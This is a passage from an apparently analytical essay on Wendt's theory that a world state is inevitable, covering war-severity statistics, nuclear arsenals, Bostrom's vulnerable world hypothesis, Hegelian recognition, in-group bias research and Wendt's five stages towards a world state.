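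The estimate is so high because the sizes of wars vary enormously. In the Correlates of War data that Braumoeller used, the Second World War caused more than 16.6 million battle deaths, while the median war between states caused about 7,900. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) describe the larger wars between 1823 and 2003 with a power law. Among wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the chance that a war causes at least *x* battle deaths is proportional to *x*<sup>−0.53</sup>. A war ten times as deadly is about 30% as likely, so huge wars are rare but not anomalous. The probability falls so slowly with size that, taken literally, the power law implies an infinite average.

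Clauset and colleagues fit a single such curve to a period that runs from muskets to nuclear missiles. If more destructive weapons alone made wars larger, the curve should have moved upwards. Clauset and colleagues attribute the largest wars to escalation, in which fighting intensifies from one year to the next. In conflicts since 1946, a tenfold rise in annual deaths was about as common as a tenfold fall. Very large civil wars tended to die down, but wars between states carried a persistent risk of getting worse. The evidence on wars between states is thinner because it covers only 18 of them.

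Critics of Braumoeller's approach object that the Correlates of War data have serious flaws and that several other heavy-tailed curves fit the sizes of wars as well as a power law does. They also point out that failing to detect a change doesn't show that nothing changed. This last objection is fair, because when a handful of wars account for most of the deaths, a real decline would take a very long time to detect.

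Results also depend on how one measures deadliness. *Is War Less Deadly?*, a chapter of an online textbook, notes that it can mean either the absolute number of deaths or deaths relative to something else. The Second World War killed more people in battle than any other war, but those deaths were a smaller share of the combatants' populations than in the Paraguayan War of 1864 to 1870, which armies fought without aircraft or tanks. A war's deadliness can depend more on how long governments are willing to keep fighting than on the weapons they use.

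Recent figures make it harder to believe that war between states is disappearing. Researchers at Uppsala University counted 65 active conflicts in 2025, according to NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026). Eight were between states, twice as many as in 2024 and the most since records began in 1946. About 244,600 people died, the highest total since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The conflict count includes some brief clashes, because the threshold is only 25 battle deaths a year. It also includes fighting between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons.

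Still, 244,600 deaths amount to about 3 for every 100,000 people alive. In the Second World War, battle deaths alone averaged roughly 120 per 100,000 people a year. The violence of 2025 was bad by the standards of recent decades but far below what great powers could inflict. According to Deudney, a large nuclear war could kill billions of people and might end the species, partly because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. The ruined harvests would hurt even an attacker who escaped retaliation.

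The record therefore neither confirms nor refutes the ratchet, because the ratchet concerns the wars that states could fight. It is stronger evidence against Wendt's remark that war between states has become almost impossible. Nuclear weapons may have prevented wars between the strongest powers, but they have not prevented smaller wars, or a war like Russia's in Ukraine, in which one side has nuclear weapons and the other has nuclear-armed supporters.

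Nuclear arsenals have not grown steadily either. Nine states hold roughly 12,000 warheads, compared with some 70,000 in the mid-1980s. States made most of that reduction without any authority above them, which suggests that they can partly reverse the build-up under anarchy. But they kept their most advanced weapons and the knowledge to build more, and their agreements have proved fragile. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. China, which was never a party to the treaty, is expanding its arsenal. Wendt could reasonably cite this as an example of how agreements fail to last when nobody can enforce them.

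### Weapons that favour the small

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that more destructive weapons lead to larger states. It holds when only big states can afford the weapons that matter, or when protection requires a large territory. Nuclear weapons do not clearly meet either condition. North Korea is poor and small, yet a modest nuclear arsenal protects it from the United States in a way that tanks never could have. If a few warheads can deter a superpower, a small state has less need to join a larger one.

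Cheap weapons can have the same effect without nuclear technology. Ukraine had almost no navy after 2022, but its missiles and sea drones drove much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from the Ukrainian coast. Drones also help attackers, so it is unclear whether small states will become safer. Still, better technology does not always favour large states. An invention that made defence cheap would weaken the pressure towards larger states even if weapons in general kept improving.

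Wendt draws the opposite conclusion from the spread of weapons. He expects small powers and groups, such as North Korea and al-Qaeda, to threaten the great powers more seriously as they acquire more destructive weapons. The great powers would then find it harder to insulate themselves from others' demands and would have more reason to accept a common authority. Deudney likewise worries that nuclear capabilities could leak to cults, gangs or revolutionary movements. Such groups weaken Kavka's point about deterrence, because a group without territory has little to retaliate against. But governments can respond without giving up control of their armies, by sharing intelligence and strengthening their own police, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

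Partial mergers may also shift the risk of war instead of reducing it. Braumoeller's analysis suggests that international orders, such as the Western liberal one, mostly keep the peace among their members but make war with rival orders more likely. A world of a few very large units might therefore be more dangerous than the present one until they all merged.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the argument from destructive technology further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which have both benefits and harms. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball mainly through luck, and asks what would have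 happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb in a kitchen from common materials.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, the world cannot reliably solve problems that require global cooperation, and motives vary so widely that at least a few people would use a weapon of mass destruction if they had one. Leaving it would require much stronger policing to stop individuals and much stronger global governance to stop states.

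For Bostrom, anarchy between states is therefore only part of the danger. The minimal world state that Wendt describes might prevent a nuclear first strike, but it would not stop someone who made a bomb in a kitchen unless it could also make every member police its own population closely. Bostrom's claim is also conditional, since he does not say that the urn certainly contains a black ball or that governments would respond in time if it did.

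A serious objection is that the remedy could be as bad as the danger. Surveillance thorough enough to catch every would-be mass murderer would also let whoever controlled it find every dissident, and a global tyranny with those powers might never fall. Bostrom acknowledges this risk. Even if his hypothesis is true, whether people should build such a system now depends on how likely a black ball is compared with a lasting tyranny, and nobody can estimate either with much confidence.

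### Why needing a government does not create one

Kavka's other objection would apply even if deterrence failed and every state knew it needed a world government. Hobbes defended obedience to an existing state by warning people what life would be like without it. *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* (Sætra 2022) extends this reasoning to the world, but Wendt agrees with Kavka that it works much less well for a government that does not yet exist. Obeying is safe once a sovereign can punish cheats, but until then a state that disarms first is vulnerable to those that have not, so each may rationally wait even though all would be better off if they acted together.

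A treaty to create a common force would not solve the problem, because its soldiers and police would also be armed and could threaten one another. They could not rely on the sovereign to restrain them, since for Hobbes the sovereign's authority depends on that same force, which may not stay united. Assuming a further power to control them leads to the same problem with that power.

Conquest avoids the problem of trust, and many large states grew that way. Some people considered it after 1945, including the American writer James Burnham, who proposed that the United States use its nuclear monopoly to destroy the Soviet Union and then set up a world government. Such a plan became far more dangerous once the Soviet Union also had the bomb. Nuclear weapons have thus strengthened the case for a single authority while largely ruling out conquest, one of the main ways larger states used to form.

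States could still form a world state by agreement, but selfish states have little reason to trust one another enough to do so. Wendt sees the attempts at collective security after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945 as signs that states have an incentive to try, but none of these attempts produced a common power. The realist Hans Morgenthau thought a world state impossible until people had a world identity comparable to nationalism. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (2025) similarly treats states' attachment to their existing identities as an obstacle to common security. Wendt sees much the same problem in the material argument, which assumes that states remain as self-interested after joining together as they were before. He therefore needs to explain why people's sense of "we" would grow beyond the state, and he does so through the desire for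 recognition.

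## How the struggle for recognition is supposed to widen political identity

Wendt takes his account of recognition from Hegel, who described in *The Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) how two people struggle to make each other acknowledge their freedom.

### Hegel's master and slave

Two people meet outside any society. Each feels certain that he is a free and independent person, but that certainty stays private until someone else confirms it. Each wants this confirmation without having to return it, so they fight, each risking death to prove that he values something more than staying alive.

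In Hegel's story, two people fight for recognition. If one kills the other, the winner gains nothing, because the dead cannot recognise him. Instead, one gives in from fear of death and becomes the other's slave. The master gains obedience and the products of the slave's work, but he is recognised only by someone he treats as a tool, which is not what he fought for. The slave sees his own skill in the things he makes and begins to think of himself as more than a tool. Hegel concludes that neither can be secure in his freedom until each recognises the other as free.

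The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social and Political Recognition* names Charles Taylor, Nancy Fraser and Axel Honneth as the main later thinkers who turned the story into theories of modern politics. In *The Struggle for Recognition* (1992), Honneth distinguished care for a person's needs, respect for them as an equal in law, and esteem for what they achieve. He held that people need all three to develop a sound sense of themselves, and that those who go without feel wronged and may rebel. In the same year, Francis Fukuyama argued in *The End of History and the Last Man* that liberal democracy satisfies the desire for recognition because it treats all citizens as equals. Fukuyama also thought that some people want others to recognise them as superior, a desire that no system of equal rights can satisfy for everyone.

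### Why actors want recognition

Wendt thinks people and states want recognition partly for safety. Someone who recognises another person accepts limits on how they may treat that person, and owes them reasons for crossing those limits. A slave, or an enemy in the state of nature, is not recognised in this way, so others may kill them as they see fit. Wendt mentions the Israeli–Palestinian conflict as a case where recognition and physical safety go together.

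In the story of ego and alter, identities already depended on others, just as nobody can be a teacher without students who treat them as one. Wendt now goes further, as he believes people can acquire and keep a self only through others. This claim is easier to accept for persons than for states. Taiwan, for example, has a government, an army and elections, even though only about a dozen states formally recognise it. Still, the lack of recognition makes it less secure, and it works hard to keep its diplomatic partners.

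Wendt's thin recognition is acceptance as an independent subject within a community of law. It is the same for everyone who has it, and corresponds to Honneth's equal respect. Thick recognition is respect for what makes someone special, which brings it closer to esteem. People can seek it for their virtue or success, and states for their rank as great powers. A nation may want others to accept it as God's chosen people. A law can grant thin recognition to everybody, but demands for thick recognition have no natural limit.

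### From recognition to a "we"

Wendt argues that recognition brings actors together, even though each seeks it to be accepted as separate. In his view, an actor that recognises others accepts limits on itself for their sake, which makes them to some degree part of itself. When both sides do this, they form a "we", but only with respect to the status they have granted each other.

Wendt's example is the mutual recognition of sovereignty by European states in 1648. It gave each state its own rights but also made it a member of a society with common rules, which the states were willing to defend against outsiders such as the Ottoman Empire. Wendt allows that they may have acted from self-interest and felt no solidarity at first. But each state held its rights only as a member of the society, and he expects states that come to appreciate this to develop some loyalty to the group.

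The argument moves quickly from a shared status to a shared concern. Two companies in a lawsuit accept the same court and each other's right to a hearing, yet neither minds if the other goes bankrupt. In the stag hunt described earlier, recognition might increase a state's trust that its neighbour will not attack without making it care at all about the neighbour's welfare. Davide Fiammenghi (2018) accepts that states which recognise one another form a primitive culture, but denies that this embeds them in a shared system of moral beliefs. In the example of 1648, the members could also unite against an outsider, which a world state would not have.

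### Why unequal recognition is unstable

An actor that desires recognition wants to receive it, not to give it. Wendt concedes that, if anything were possible, an actor might most like to dominate, because recognising others restricts what it may do. Unequal recognition ranges from slavery, which gives the slave no standing, to societies like France before the Revolution, where peasants had some standing but less than nobles. Wendt thinks all such arrangements fail in the long run.

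Attempts to keep people subordinate fail partly because suppression takes a lot of resources. People who lack something they care about deeply will obey half-heartedly, so their rulers must rely on force. Even Hobbes considered force a less efficient and less stable basis for order than legitimacy. Once the subordinate people begin to resist, suppressing them takes even more resources.

The other weakness, which Hegel saw in the master's victory, is that recognition is worth having only from someone whose judgement counts, and the master has decided that the slave's does not. A dictator who orders a crowd to applaud learns nothing about his popularity. To get meaningful recognition, the dominant party must eventually treat the other as an equal who is free to withhold it.

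But masters can get recognition from other masters. Slave owners in the American South had the esteem of other slave owners and did not need it from the people they enslaved. A great power can likewise value the regard of other great powers and ignore everyone else. So Hegel's point shows that each actor needs some equals, not that everyone must be equal. The argument must then rely mostly on the difficulty of suppression, which varies with how well rulers can watch and divide their subjects.

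Wendt accepts that unequal orders have lasted for centuries, which he attributes to people's fear for their lives, the force that rulers command, and the difficulty of organising a revolt. Subordinate people may also have learned to think that they deserve no better. Even then, he says, recognition is in their objective interest, and they will struggle for it once they become aware of the need. This makes the claim hard to test, because a revolt supports it but even a long peace is not evidence against it.

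Wendt argues that recognition can matter as much as safety, citing suicide bombers and the willingness of soldiers and revolutionaries to die. But soldiers also fight for their comrades or because their government conscripts them, so their sacrifices are weak evidence for any single motive.

### Individuals and groups

People get much of their identity from the groups they belong to, and do not easily swap one nation for another. Wendt therefore describes a struggle for recognition between individuals and between groups at the same time. Inside a group, members first seek recognition from one another, sometimes because membership gives them privileges over outsiders. Even after all the citizens of a country have won equal rights, foreigners need not respect those rights, and in war may kill them solely because of their nationality. In this sense, Wendt regards territorial sovereignty itself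 as a form of unequal recognition.

Groups want recognition too, because their members share a fate. If other states deny that a nation has any right to exist, each of its citizens is in danger, whatever their standing at home. A group that joins a larger one will also want the other members to accept its differences, as a person does when joining a group. On Wendt's account, a world state would therefore have to recognise nations as well as persons.

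To simplify, Wendt sets aside struggles inside states and treats states as the relevant groups at the start. He admits that domestic struggles may break up existing states, but thinks the system will still end in a world state.

### Leaving Hegel and Fukuyama behind

Hegel thought that the struggle between individuals produces solidarity and, eventually, a state, but he did not expect the same of states, which he saw as self-sufficient. Wendt applies Hegel's reasoning about individuals to states, and notes that some critics have called Hegel inconsistent for not doing so. He adds that Hegel did not foresee how destructive war would become, and that a state that cannot protect its people from nuclear missiles is no longer self-sufficient.

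In Fukuyama's account, history also ends with many states, even though he calls deep attachment to a nation irrational. Wendt finds this puzzling, because if history is the gradual victory of reason, it should not stop while people still have irrational loyalties. Fukuyama could reply that liberal democracies rarely fight one another, so their citizens can have peace and recognition without a common government. Wendt would have to answer that peace among sovereign states is not secure enough, since any of them could still decide to use force.

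### Solidarity or only tolerance?

The political scientist Brian Greenhill compared Wendt's account with findings from psychology in *Recognition and Collective Identity Formation in International Politics* (2008). Sociological theories of identity supported the idea that a self depends on recognition, but much of the experimental work on groups did not support the further claim that recognition creates an overarching identity. Greenhill concluded that without a credible mechanism for creating such an identity, the theory does not predict fundamental change in the international system.

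The social psychologist Henri Tajfel began these experiments with schoolboys in Bristol around 1970. In one version, he told the boys that he had grouped them by their preference for paintings by Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky, but he had assigned them at random. Each boy then divided points worth a little money between an anonymous member of his own group and an anonymous member of the other. He could not give any to himself.

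The boys had to choose from fixed pairs of numbers. One list ran as follows, with intermediate steps between the pairs shown:

| Choice | Own group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Widest lead for own group | 7 | 1 |
| Equal shares | 13 | 13 |
| Most for own group, and most in total | 19 | 25 |

*The Effect of Trait Self-Awareness, Self-Reflection, and Perceptions of Choice Meaningfulness*, a later study that used such lists, calls the first of these strategies "maximum difference". Tajfel found that it attracted the boys even though it gave their own group fewer points. Each step down the list gives the boy's own group one more point and the other group two more. A boy who refuses that step to keep his group ahead acts as if he gave the other group's welfare a weight below −0.5, which is well within the range where cooperation in the stag hunt is never the better choice.

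Other researchers have found similar favouritism with equally trivial groups. In *Is Social Categorization Spatially Organized in a "Mental Line"?*, 40 people joined a team named after their favourite colour. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their feelings about their own team at 3.04 on average and about the other team at 2.56. *Is in-group bias culture-dependent?* pooled studies from 18 societies and found that the strength of the bias varies between them. Competition within a group can also weaken the bias. In *The Destructive Effect of Ingroup Competition on Ingroup Favoritism*, an experiment with 139 people, some had to compete with members of their own group, and this reduced their preference for it.

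Experiments like Tajfel's may exaggerate how biased people are in ordinary life. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of classic studies in social psychology, points out that his method stops people from rewarding merit, need or past favours, leaving little except group membership to guide them. Participants may also guess what the experimenter expects. More importantly for Wendt, Tajfel's experiments involved no recognition between participants, so they show how easily people divide into "us" and "them" but not what happens when one group treats the other as an equal.

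The psychologists Simon, Mommert and Renger later tested that directly in *Reaching across group boundaries* (2015) by varying how much respect participants received from members of another group. Participants who received more respect were more willing to see both groups as one. A second experiment repeated the result and also let participants answer that the two were subgroups of a larger group. Respect from members of their own group did not have the same effect. These findings support Wendt more than any evidence Greenhill could draw on in 2008, and the larger group with subgroups resembles the world state Wendt has in mind. But participants in a laboratory give up very little by agreeing to share a group with strangers.

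Respecting others as equals may also lead people to tolerate them without any common identity, even while disliking how they live. In *Does Respect Foster Tolerance?*, Zitzmann, Loreth and colleagues (2021) combined 11 large data sets from Germany, Poland, the United States and Brazil. They included only people who disapproved of the group they were judging, because they define tolerance as requiring disapproval. An increase of one standard deviation in respect was associated with an increase of 0.25 standard deviations in tolerance (95% interval 0.16 to 0.34).

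Results over time were less consistent. Among Muslims in Germany, respect for Jews and tolerance of them were closely related in a single survey, with a coefficient of 0.69. When the researchers used respect in one survey to predict tolerance in a later one, the coefficient fell to −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient over time was 0.60 for feminists, whom many of the same participants also disapproved of. So respect sometimes comes before greater tolerance, but a link within a single survey may have other causes.

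Zitzmann and colleagues also suggest that Wendt may have cause and effect reversed. They describe shared group membership as a source of equal respect. For example, people who disagree about religion can respect each other as fellow citizens because they already share a country. If shared membership usually has to come first, recognition between states cannot create it from nothing, though each might strengthen the other once some common institution exists.

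Why people tolerate each other also matters. *The Different Faces of Social Tolerance* distinguishes tolerance based on respect from tolerance practised to keep the peace. In four samples of 210 to 1,046 people, those who scored higher on the respectful kind were less prejudiced, with coefficients between −0.28 and −0.52. For the peace-keeping kind, the coefficients were between 0.04 and −0.09. The study cannot show whether tolerance or lower prejudice came first, and findings about people may not apply to states. But if states respect borders mainly to avoid trouble, as Wendt allows they may have done in 1648, these results give little reason to expect affection to follow.

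### Does disrespect lead to war?

Wendt suggests that the desire for recognition may explain much of the power politics, including war, that neorealists attribute to the search for security. He refers readers to the political scientist Erik Ringmar as a starting point for the evidence.

Ringmar's *Identity, Interest and Action* (1996) studies Sweden's entry into the Thirty Years War in 1630. Swedish leaders wanted other rulers to accept their country as a power of full standing, but the Holy Roman Emperor's side had turned Swedish envoys away from peace talks at Lübeck the year before. Ringmar argues that Sweden fought to win the recognition it could not get by asking. But the emperor's armies had reached the Baltic coast, which also gave Sweden an ordinary security reason to fight.

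Michelle Murray, in *The Struggle for Recognition in International Relations* (2019), compares Germany and the United States around 1900. Both were rising powers that built battle fleets and claimed great-power rank. Britain came to accept American predominance in the western hemisphere but treated the German fleet as a threat. Murray argues that by refusing to recognize Germany as a great power, Britain helped make it the challenger it feared. The comparison is useful because the two countries had similar ambitions, but a realist would also predict Britain's different responses, since the German fleet was just across the North Sea and the American fleet was an ocean away.

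Thomas Lindemann argues in *Causes of War* that leaders become more willing to fight when an opponent humiliates them, and that crises are easier to settle when each side protects the other's dignity. The Cuban Missile Crisis fits this argument well. After Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, John F. Kennedy told his officials not to boast of a victory. But Kennedy also promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, so the Soviet Union received concessions as well as courtesy.

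Larger data sets suggest that these cases are not isolated. In *Why Nations Fight* (2010), Richard Ned Lebow classified the motives behind 94 wars since 1648 that involved great or rising powers. He attributed 58% to standing and only 18% to security, though these figures depend on his own reading of why leaders acted. Jonathan Renshon avoided that problem in *Fighting for Status* (2017) by measuring status through the diplomats that states send to one another. He found that states with less status than their power would lead them to expect were more likely to start conflicts. In an experiment with political and military leaders on a course at Harvard, he also found that fear of losing status made them more likely to keep putting money into a failing investment.

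This evidence makes it hard to claim that states care only about safety. But most of it concerns rank rather than equality. Every state can have equal rights, but a state can rise in rank only if another falls. A state that wants to be a great power may seek respect for itself by refusing it to others. Vladimir Putin complained for years that the West did not treat Russia as an equal, and in 2021 published an essay denying that Ukrainians were a separate people. The desire for rank can cause wars without pushing the system towards a world state.

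Groups in conflict can also misjudge how much recognition they have. Nasie (2025), in *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict*, surveyed 252 Jewish and 199 Arab citizens of Israel in February 2025, during a period of severe tension. About 64% of the Jewish participants and 84% of the Arab participants said that the other group deserved respect as human beings, but both groups underestimated how much the other respected them. Nasie then showed the real figures to participants in a second study of 326 people. They felt more respected and more hopeful, which in turn made them more willing to meet members of the other group, although the effects were more limited among Arab participants.

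The finding is encouraging for Wendt because it suggests that some conflicts over recognition rest on mistakes that people can correct. It also shows that many people can grant the other side thin recognition while the conflict goes on. Jews and Arabs in Israel disagree about land, security and the character of the state, and they can respect each other as human beings without resolving those disagreements.

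### Can anyone be fully recognised?

The political theorist Patchen Markell doubts that the desire for recognition can ever be satisfied. In *Bound by Recognition* (2003), he argues that people who seek recognition hope to control their own lives once others see them as they really are. But others are free to respond unpredictably, and a person's identity keeps changing as they act. Markell thinks people should accept these limits instead of demanding a recognition that would remove them.

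Epstein, Lindemann and Sending (2018) apply a similar argument to world politics in *Frustrated sovereigns*, which introduces a *Review of International Studies* issue on misrecognition, the failure to obtain the recognition one seeks. They argue that actors want recognition in order to gain more capacity to act, and that the ideal behind this desire, which they call "sovereign agency", is unattainable. Failure is therefore part of the desire itself. Other contributors study Ghana under Kwame Nkrumah, the Indian state and French jihadists, and Ayşe Zarakol argues that sovereign equality is itself a form of misrecognition.

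If they are right, Wendt has a serious problem, because he expects a world state to be stable by satisfying everyone's desire for recognition, and on this view nothing can satisfy that desire. The desire might even work against a world state, because a government that wants more capacity to act will not easily give up the right to decide when to use its army.

Wendt can answer that he never required full satisfaction. In his 2003 article, he accepts that struggles for thick recognition never end, and asks only that people come to pursue them without violence and under the authority of the state. Many countries manage this. Quebec nationalists have sought recognition of their nation for decades, and in 1980 and 1995 they held referendums on leaving Canada instead of raising an army. Thin recognition is a more modest goal, and courts can protect it even for people whom their neighbours despise.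 A defender could add that giving up some freedom of action may let an actor do more overall. Citizens who cannot lawfully attack each other can spend their time and money on other things, and states that did not have to prepare for war could do the same.

The comparison with Quebec leaves out how such disputes became peaceful. Canada already had courts, elections and police when the referendums took place, and each side could expect the other to respect the result. States have no such authority above them while they decide whether to create one. Until they do, the growing destructiveness of war would have to restrain their quarrels over rank and respect.

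## The five stages from a war of all against all to a world state

Wendt describes five stages driven by increasingly destructive war and the desire for recognition. In each of the first four, anarchy lets people or states fight for recognition that others deny them, while the arms race makes the fighting more destructive. States eventually accept a rule that removes the cause of that fight, but the rule leaves another demand for recognition unmet, and the process continues.

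| Stage | Who recognises whom | What the rules forbid or require | Why it is unstable | What solves the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nobody | Nothing | Conquered peoples rebel, and equal rivals exhaust each other | States recognise each other's sovereignty |
| Society of states | States recognise states | No conquest, but limited war is allowed | War costs more, and people do not want to die in it | States give up war |
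| World society | States also recognise foreign individuals | Peaceful settlement of disputes | Nobody has to help the victim of an aggressor | States promise to defend each other |
| Collective security | As before, with a duty of mutual aid | Defence of any member under attack | Members can leave, rearm or withdraw recognition | States hand authority over force to a common body |
| World state | Everyone, as an enforceable right | No organised violence without common authority | Nothing internal, in Wendt's view | |

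The stages are logical problems, not historical periods. Wendt puts them in this order because the earlier problems seem to need fewer preconditions to solve, so states will probably solve them first. But states might also skip a stage, solve several problems at once, or return to an earlier stage. He claims only that they will eventually more than make up for any setback.

### From enmity to limited war

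The first stage, the system of states, is the Hobbesian culture of enemies, in which individuals do not yet count as actors. In Wendt's account, if one of two enemy states is much stronger, it conquers the other and goes on to face its next rival. A long run of conquests could leave a single state. This would be a world state, reached without the middle stages, if the conqueror granted its subjects equal standing, and an unstable empire if it did not.

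Two equally strong states have to keep preparing for war, which becomes more expensive as weapons improve. Eventually, either one state gains the advantage or both tire of the struggle and recognise each other, which frees resources for other purposes, including struggles with third parties. Wendt calls this a stylised account of how European states reached the Peace of Westphalia, and in 2003 he thought one might expect something similar between Israelis and Palestinians. More than twenty years later they still have no settlement, and they fit the description badly because Israel is far stronger. Exhaustion does not force a state to concede if it can keep its opponent subdued and is willing to bear the burden of doing so.

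Mutual recognition produces a society of states, a term Wendt takes from Hedley Bull, who argued that states can share rules without sharing a government. This is the Lockean culture of rivals, in which states may still fight limited wars and do not recognise one another's citizens.

Wendt thinks that citizens will turn against these limited wars. When an enemy might wipe out their state, citizens fight for their own standing as well as the state's. Once other states accept their state's existence, citizens have less to gain by dying for it, and they press their leaders to be more cautious. This resembles the theory of the democratic peace, according to which democracies rarely fight each other partly because their voters would suffer the consequences. But Wendt leaves open whether democracy is necessary, since other kinds of government might also respond to pressure from citizens.

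This step has a gap, because citizens who do not want to die in a war may still be willing to let foreigners die in it. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over Kosovo and lost no troops in combat, while Human Rights Watch estimated that about 500 civilians died. Pressure from voters can lead a government to fight from a safe distance instead of giving up war, and it does not by itself make anyone recognise the people on the other side.

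Wendt accepts that states can return to an earlier stage, as they did in the Second World War. He argues that even an Axis victory would only have delayed the process. The conquered peoples would have broken up the empire, or the Axis would have had to recognise them and so create a world state.

### When A defends B

States that give up war as a way of settling disputes form a world society. They recognise foreign individuals as well as foreign states, but they can remain indifferent to what happens to one another. If a revolution brings an aggressive government to power, its victims cannot count on help from other states.

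Wendt uses three states to show why this would change. A and B live in peace, so neither has to pay to guard their common border. C then threatens to destroy B but does not threaten A. If C succeeds, A will have a hostile army on a border that used to be safe, so A has an interest in helping B. B would have the same interest if C threatened A. Wendt concludes that both have reason to care about each other's fate and form a permanent alliance. He adds that states that see this will survive more often than those that do not, and so will come to dominate the system.

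A will help B if the increase in B's chance of survival, multiplied by the harm B's fall would do to A, exceeds A's losses from helping. In an invented example, suppose B has a 50% chance of surviving alone and an 80% chance with A's help, B's fall would do A 10 units of harm, and A would lose 2 units by helping. Helping spares A an expected 0.3 × 10 = 3 units of harm, so A helps. With different numbers, the condition could easily fail.

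Suppose there is a second neighbour, D, in exactly A's position. If both help, B's chance rises only to 88%. If D helps, A's help is worth 0.08 × 10 = 0.8, which is less than A loses by helping, so A would rather leave the work to D. D reasons the same way about A. Each will help only if it thinks the other is less than about 45% likely to do so. If each helps with that probability, B fights alone about 30% of the time.

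A sense of "we" would solve this problem. If B would lose 40 by being destroyed, and A gives B's losses half the weight of its own, then A treats B's fall as a loss of 30, and helping B is worth 2.4 to A even after D has joined. But Wendt's three-state case is supposed to explain how states come to care about each other, so he cannot assume that they already do.

A may also stay out because it is far away, because B can manage alone, because C is too strong for help to matter, or because C might strike back. Several of these reasons affected how states responded to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Estonia and Lithuania, which border Russia or its exclave of Kaliningrad, gave Ukraine a much larger share of their national income than Spain or Italy did. NATO governments sent weapons but not troops because they feared a war with a nuclear power.

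Waltz could accept the whole example, since two states that ally against a dangerous third are balancing. But he would dispute that the alliance becomes permanent once C is gone. A's concern for its own border also gives it no reason to defend a country on another continent. The example explains regional alliances well, but universal collective security requires members to defend victims whose defeat would hardly affect them.

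### Why Wendt does not stop at collective security

Collective security corresponds to the Kantian culture of friends. Wendt sees regional examples in the Concert of Europe, through which the great powers managed their relations after 1815, and in NATO's survival after the Cold War. He also mentions the coalition that the United States assembled for the 1991 Gulf War. He thinks a sense of common fate best explains all three, though American power and an interest in oil would explain much of the Gulf War coalition.

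Many people who want peace would be content to stop at this stage. Korab-Karpowicz (2018), in *Why a World State Is Unnecessary*, argues that the United Nations can be the final form of international organisation rather than a step towards a world government. States would keep their sovereignty, and diplomacy could make the organisation work better. But he acknowledges that its security system functions only when the major powers agree, which they have not done for most of its history. He blames this on ideological and cultural differences, not on the organisation. Wendt would answer that a system that depends on the major powers' agreement cannot protect anyone from those powers.

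Kant was less settled on the question than people often suppose. In a 1784 essay he seemed to favour a federation with power to enforce its decisions, but in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he chose a voluntary one and called it a second-best solution. He feared despotism, and he also thought that nobody could enforce political authority over the whole globe and that states would never give up their sovereignty. Wendt replies that modern technology has removed the problem of distance, but this doesn't explain why states would agree to give up their sovereignty.

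Wendt relies on two weaknesses of collective security to explain why it would give way to a world state. First, a sovereign member could lawfully leave and arm itself for aggression. Even if every state disarmed first, as Kant proposed, one of them could rearm later. Second, each member keeps the right to decide alone that some foreigners no longer count and may be killed. A state might promise never to use that right and keep its word for generations, but others would still depend on it not changing its mind. Realists usually raise a different objection, that collective security fails when it is most needed because each member leaves the fighting to others. Wendt thinks a shared identity would reduce this problem, and points out that if the system did fail in this way, the world would fall back towards rivalry rather than move on to a world state.

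Collective security might break down because of these weaknesses, but states would not necessarily replace it with something stronger. Wendt offers three reasons to think they would.

### Memory, hypocrisy and enforceable rights

States that have escaped from war may remember what it was like. Wendt thinks that memories of the two world wars helped to integrate Europe, and that painful events followed worldwide could have the same effect globally. He mentions the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a possible future regional nuclear war. Hobbes's warning about life without a government cannot by itself explain how people create one, but it would then influence people who had recently lived without one.

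The years after 1945 are a good test, because people remembered war and feared a worse one. *Reader's Digest* was still serialising a book by an advocate of world government in 1950, according to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, and members of the US Congress had introduced numerous resolutions supporting a world federation. Korab-Karpowicz reports that the outbreak of the Korean War that year replaced hopes for world government with suspicion and fear. Western Europe did integrate, but it had American protection and a common opponent. Memories of war can even weaken collective security. In the 1930s, many people in Britain and France remembered the First World War so vividly that they did not want to risk another war to stop Hitler.

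Wendt's next reason is consistency. If states already defend one another even when they are not in danger themselves, they have accepted the obligation in practice. He thinks their only remaining reason for refusing to make it binding is to keep the option of breaking it, and that states which see themselves as civilised and law-abiding will find this hard to justify. He borrows the philosopher Jon Elster's phrase "the civilizing force of hypocrisy" to describe how people who publicly defend themselves by appealing to a principle can find that they have to live up to it.

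But a state that honestly intends to keep its promise may still refuse to have it enforced, because it distrusts whoever would enforce it. A loyal friend might likewise not want a court to decide what friendship requires, especially if the judges could be biased or wrong. NATO's founding treaty obliges each member to assist a victim of attack with "such action as it deems necessary". This wording has let members interpret their own obligation since 1949, and that freedom has not pushed them towards a common sovereign.

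Wendt calls the last reason crucial, because the other two only remove objections to a world state and give nobody a motive to want one. He argues that recognition is a kind of charity if it depends on the giver's goodwill. To be truly recognised is to have a right, which means that others have a duty and somebody can enforce it. Ukraine's experience supports this argument to some extent. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later, and no authority could make it leave.

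This is in tension with Hegel's account of the master and slave, in which recognition is worthless if it is forced. Wendt can partly resolve the tension by distinguishing between creating a law and enforcing it. Citizens can freely support a right to equal treatment and also want the police to protect it when some of them would rather ignore it. This argument works only if states join willingly, and the strongest states have the least obvious reason to do so.

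### What great powers would gain

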